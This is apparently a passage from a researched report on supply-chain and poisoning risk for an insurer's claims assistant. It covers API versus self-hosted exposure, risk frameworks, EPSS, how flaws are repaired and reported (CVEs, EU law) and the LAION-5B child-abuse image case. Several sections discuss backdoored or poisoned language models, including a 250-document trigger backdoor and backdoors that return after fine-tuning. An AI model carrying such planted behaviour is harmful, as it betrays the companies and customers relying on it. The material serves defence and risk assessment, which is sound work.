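This also lets the insurer judge a safeguard without knowing the probability of poisoning. An audit that costs $10,000 a year and would avoid $192,000 of losses pays for itself if the chance of this misbehaviour is above about 5% a year. The insurer may not know whether poisoning is that likely, but ordinary bias in old claims could cause the same overpayments, and the audit would catch those too.

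This calculation may not produce a useful upper limit for an agent that can run commands, because an attacker could use stolen credentials to access much more than the assistant. The insurer should isolate the agent or remove its permission to run commands before estimating the loss.

### The same service through a provider's API

Suppose the insurer replaces its own model with one that it uses through a provider's API and keeps its application and gateway. Its exposure changes as follows:

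| Risk | Change for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the insurer's own model server | Disappears |
| Harmful code in a downloaded model file | Disappears |
| Malicious packages in the application or gateway | No change in likelihood |
| Theft of a provider's key from the gateway | Rises |
| Exposure of claims outside the company | Rises |
| A change of model without the insurer's knowledge | Rises, unless the provider offers fixed versions |
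| Flaws in the provider's servers and packages | Becomes invisible |
| Planted behaviour in the model | Becomes harder to detect, because the insurer can't scan the weights |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Remains invisible in most cases |

The key is a new risk because a thief could use it from anywhere, whereas a key to the insurer's own model would be much less useful outside the insurer's network. The gateway hasn't changed, so the chance of installing a malicious LiteLLM release is the same as before, but such a release could now steal something more valuable.

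After the move, the insurer's scanner would report fewer flaws even if the provider's security were terrible, so a shorter report is no evidence of improvement. The risks the scanner no longer detects may well be smaller than before, because a large provider probably patches its servers faster than an insurer does. The insurer should still mark them as unknown, not as zero, and ask the provider how quickly it fixes serious flaws and whether anyone independent has checked.

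The move therefore suits a company that struggles to update its own servers better than one that worries mainly about keeping its claims confidential. The scenarios for training-data flaws barely change, because the insurer still decides what the model can do.

### How the procedure compares with published frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The first four steps of the procedure are mostly mapping, and the estimates are measuring. NIST's more general cybersecurity framework has six functions: identify, protect, detect, respond, recover and, since 2024, govern. Both frameworks help a company assign the work and check that no stage is missed, but the company has to choose its own numbers. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* argues that existing NIST and ISO frameworks need stronger measures designed for language models.

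OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications works better as a checklist for finding scenarios. Its categories for supply chain, data and model poisoning, and excessive agency are especially relevant here. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* matches each category to the closest standard types of software weakness. For poisoning, these are failures to verify where data came from or to check its signature. A company that fixes both can still train on poisoned documents from a genuine source.

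MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It can help the insurer make its scenarios more realistic by showing how an attacker might get from a poisoned dataset or a stolen key to a harmful result. A technique's presence in the catalogue doesn't show how common it is.

None of the OWASP, MITRE or NIST material gives the probability that a particular deployment will suffer an incident. The insurer could use the OWASP and MITRE material to decide what to assess and the NIST frameworks to organise the work, then estimate that probability itself.

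### Whether such assessments predict incidents

The best evidence is for EPSS, which covers only one part of the procedure. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. Empirical Security builds the model, so an independent test would be more convincing.

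In Cyentia's results for EPSS version 3, a company that fixed every flaw with a score of at least 10% would cover 80% of the exploited flaws, and half of the flaws it fixed would be exploited ones. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would take about six times as much work for the same coverage. These results are a good reason to use EPSS to set priorities, but they measure exploitation across many organisations and don't show whether a company can predict its own incidents.

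No published study appears to have tested a complete assessment like the one described here. To do so, researchers would need to collect estimates from many companies and compare them with the incidents that followed. Companies rarely disclose such incidents, and an accurate assessment can look wrong if it prompts a company to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

Detailed assessments also take a lot of work. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, says that in-depth analysis of each flaw in its context may be the most effective approach but is hard to do on systems with thousands of flaws. The insurer could reasonably use EPSS and the KEV catalogue to sort most of its flaws and save the full procedure for components that can reach customer data, credentials or payments.

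Any estimate also needs regular updates. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the number of new high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself. Past figures, such as the 6% of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, may be a poor guide if discoveries keep increasing this quickly.

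The insurer can test some of its assumptions without waiting for an incident. It can get r from its installation logs, which show how often its machines download new packages. It can also publish a harmless new version of one of its internal packages and count how many machines install it within two hours. If a supposedly pinned service installs the new version, the insurer has found a mistake in its assessment.

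## How are upstream flaws reported and repaired, and who is responsible?

A company can fix a flawed package by installing a corrected version, and a tampered model file by replacing it. Bad training data is much harder to repair, because deleting it doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Reporting works best for software packages, whose flaws routinely get public identifiers. Flaws in models rarely get them. Since September 2026, EU law has required companies that sell software to report some flaws.

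### Repairing a package or a model file

Once a package's maintainers release a corrected version, the insurer pins that version, rebuilds the application and restarts it, because a running program keeps the old code in memory. The insurer can confirm the repair by checking which version is running.

Replacing a model takes more work. If the insurer learned that somebody had tampered with the base model behind its claims assistant, it would have to:

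1. Take the assistant out of service. If the file could run code, change every key that the affected machines could reach.
2. Get a clean copy of the base model and compare its hash with one from a reliable source.
3. Fine-tune the clean copy on the old claims, because the current assistant started from the tampered weights.
4. Repeat the tests that the old assistant passed, since the new one won't behave identically.
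5. Find the other copies, including backups and compressed versions, and delete them.

The insurer can take the third step only if it kept its fine-tuning data. The fifth step is easy to forget, but a company that stores its own copies of models will still have a flawed one after the publisher withdraws it.

### Why deleting data doesn't repair a model

A model learns in many small steps. In simplified form, each one is:

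```text
W(t+1) = W(t) − η × G(W(t), batch t)
```

W(t) is the weights before step t, and batch t is the text used in that step. G, the gradient, measures how changing each weight would affect the model's error on that text, and η sets the size of the change. A poisoned document in batch 1,000 shifts the weights slightly, and every later step starts from the shifted weights. The developer can't undo its effect by subtracting that one change at the end, because all the later changes would have been different without it.

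The reliable remedy is to train the model again without the bad documents. The insurer could redo its own fine-tuning this way, but only the developer could retrain the base model, at far greater cost. Every company with a model derived from that base would then have to rebuild its own.

Machine unlearning methods try to avoid full retraining. In one method, the developer splits the data into parts in advance, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the bad data is all in one part, the developer retrains only that part's model. This doesn't help much when the poison is scattered. If the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor were spread at random over 100 parts, about 92 of the parts would contain at least one.

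Other methods train the existing model further until it no longer shows the effects of the bad data. Some backdoors seemed to disappear during fine-tuning and later came back, which is a reason to doubt such repairs, although those experiments did not test methods designed for unlearning. A better test would compare the repaired model with one trained without the bad data, but unlearning is supposed to avoid the expense of training that second model.

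All of these methods also require someone to first identify the bad documents, or at least the behaviour they caused. For most companies, it is more realistic to switch to another base model or restrict what the current one can do.

### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models made by the non-profit LAION, contains more than 5.85 billion links to images on the public web but not the images themselves (LAION, 2023). On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset that day and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

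The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. According to LAION (2024), child-protection organisations supplied over 16 million hashes of known illegal images and links. LAION compared them with hashes of its own dataset's images, which it had calculated in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed how attackers could swap images. This let LAION find illegal images without opening them. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found.

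LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But the bound covers only exact matches to images the organisations already knew about, so it excludes unreported images and resized copies of known ones. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that had a very high automated "unsafe" score and suspicious words in their text, which may have removed some of the images that matching missed.

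Removing so many entries also hid the 2,236 links to illegal images among millions of harmless ones. People with old copies can compare them with the new version and delete whatever is missing from it. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, that comparison would have produced a directory of illegal images.

LAION could withdraw its list of links, but it couldn't delete images that other people had already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them.

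Cleaning up a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had used LAION-5B. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images. One of these, an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, remained easy to obtain until the company Runway ML removed it, about eight months after LAION had withdrawn the dataset.

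Runway's action limited new downloads but could not repair or recall the copies people already had. Even a new model trained on the cleaned dataset might still have been able to produce illegal images. The 1,008 links made up only 0.000017% of the original dataset, and a model may be able to produce such images by combining what it learned from legal ones.

LAION also objected that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or even months. LAION acted quickly once it knew, so an earlier private warning would probably have led to an earlier withdrawal.

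### Whether a flawed model can get a CVE

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE IDs. Many are software suppliers that cover their own products, and others include research groups, bug-bounty companies and national security teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the authority whose remit best fits the flaw, often the supplier, the first chance to issue an ID. If the flaw is public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is real and, if it is, have another authority issue the ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

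The rules don't exclude AI models, and an authority must not grant or refuse an ID solely because a flaw involves AI. It may issue an ID when someone has modified a product to add a backdoor, but it doesn't have to, so a tampered copy of a well-known model could qualify. A dataset would qualify only if it counted as a product with an exploitable weakness, which is harder to argue. Authorities should not issue IDs for products that were never publicly available, so the insurer's in-house model and a developer's private training data would normally get none.

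NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against most CVEs for models. Any model can leak some training data or respond badly to a carefully designed input, so an ID for one model would give customers little information. If a model file runs code when it loads, the flaw is in the format or the loading software. For example, the CVE Program's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes a flaw that malicious model repositories could exploit to run code. The ID covers the Transformers library, where one correction can protect users from all such repositories.

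NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for deliberately backdoored weights, though it would usually prefer to track these through records of where a model came from. The exception deserves more emphasis than NVIDIA gives it, because a backdoored model is a specific file with its own hash, and a public ID would give thousands of companies something to search for in their AIBOMs. The rules recommend an ID whether or not a fix exists.

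Few CVEs concern attacks on AI models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.05% were ordinary flaws in AI software, and 0.52%, or fewer than 700 entries, involved attacks aimed at AI models or systems, such as adversarial inputs. The second figure depends on how well the agents sorted the entries. In October 2025 a working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE IDs.

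The rules also leave a gap for copied code. Products that share the same faulty code must share one ID, but a CVE record has to name at least one affected product, not all of them. A record for vLLM could therefore omit SGLang and still meet this requirement, even though SGLang had copied the code.

Customers of a model API will see even fewer CVEs. OpenAI (2025) says it generally issues CVE IDs for flaws in software it distributes but not for problems on its own servers. It also excludes unsafe model behaviour, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, from its policy and directs those reports to separate channels.

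### Other ways to report a flaw

A person who finds a flaw in a model can report it directly to the vendor, if the vendor accepts reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies. Theft of a model through repeated queries was in scope in 90% of cases, prompt injection in 71% and hallucination in 17%.

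The study classifies 103 vendors as "restrictive", a group that includes vendors that refuse AI reports and vendors with no reporting channel at all. Vendors with no channel probably make up most of the group. The insurer should therefore ask a vendor where to send a report before it needs to send one.

The AI Incident Database, a public, volunteer-maintained collection, accepts a wider range of cases, including harm such as discrimination and misinformation as well as security failures. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from it, up to December 2024. However, its reports don't identify a product and version for a scanner to look for. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposed a separate database for AI vulnerabilities that would cover flaws in training data and model design.

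Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received authority, under a six-month pilot, to issue CVE IDs for flaws that their own models discover in certain software. The pilot doesn't create a way to report backdoors in the models themselves.

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced an AI incident response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The framework advises security teams on detecting, containing and repairing problems such as data poisoning. It is meant for the company with the problem, so it doesn't ensure that other users of the same dataset find out.

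### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell such products in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The table is based on *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

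| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Manufacturers file these reports on a single website, which passes them to ENISA and national response teams. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

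If LiteLLM's maker counts as a manufacturer and learned of the October attack on the 21st, and the attack was a severe incident under the Act, the maker had to submit an early warning by 22 October, a notification by 24 October and a final report by 24 November.

These duties also cover products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains. But manufacturers generally don't have to report a flaw that a researcher finds in good faith and that no attacker has used. Most of the Act's other duties, including handling vulnerabilities and supplying security updates, start on 11 December 2027.

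The Act treats open-source developers more lightly. A "steward" is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* says stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators from 11 December 2027. Their reporting duties start the same day, and ENISA limits these duties to the extent of the steward's involvement in a product's development. A volunteer who publishes code without commercial activity would normally be neither a steward nor a manufacturer. A company that sells open-source software may be a manufacturer with the full duties.

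It is less clear whether the Act covers a model file by itself. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code", and model weights are numbers, which may not count as code. The Act much more clearly covers a commercial product that contains a model.

The AI Act applies to models directly. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build the models into their own systems, in addition to the public summary of training data. Providers of free open-source models don't have to give this technical information unless the models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also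 report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes a model as a new provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The insurer would use far less, so it would not count as a new provider.

None of this guarantees the insurer a prompt warning about poisoned training data, so it should ask for one in its contracts. A large customer may be able to negotiate a deadline for incident notices and advance warning of model changes. Standard terms for model APIs usually don't promise correct answers, and they often limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the insurer paid $60,000 that year and lost $208,000, as in the overpayment example, it might recover less than a third of its loss. Open-source licences such as Apache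 2.0 generally offer no warranty and exclude most liability.

### Vendors, deployers or volunteers

One argument for placing duties on vendors is that they can repair the product and usually know who bought it. Another is that voluntary reporting has left gaps, such as the 96 AI vendors without a reporting channel. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) expects the new duties to put more pressure on companies to fix flaws as well as disclose them. The arguments against are that a 24-hour deadline takes staff away from the repair, and that each additional agency that learns of an unfixed flaw could leak it. The Act partly addresses the risk of leaks by allowing authorities to delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances.

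Vendors can reasonably reply that they don't decide what their customers connect to a model. The insurer chooses whether its assistant can approve payments, so it should be responsible for that choice. But the insurer can't be expected to find a backdoor in a model whose weights it never receives. A contract that leaves the insurer with the whole loss also gives the provider little reason to look for one.

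Volunteer maintainers are often the only people who know a package well enough to fix it safely, which is the best argument for giving them some responsibility. But their work is unpaid, and AI has made it harder. The CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July forum describe maintainers receiving more duplicate and false reports, some so long that it is hard to tell whether the flaw is real. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation said companies that depend on open-source software should contribute patches, expertise and tools. A legal deadline for volunteers would add to their work without giving them any more time, and some might stop maintaining their packages.

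Companies may find it increasingly easy to help. At the same forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human, although people still review them. The insurer could send the maintainers a fix like this with a test that demonstrates the flaw, which would save them much of the work.

That kind of help doesn't work for a backdoored model that an anonymous user uploaded for free. The uploader may have planted the flaw, the hub didn't train the model, and there may be no clean version to restore. In practice, the company that chose to deploy the model will usually bear the loss.
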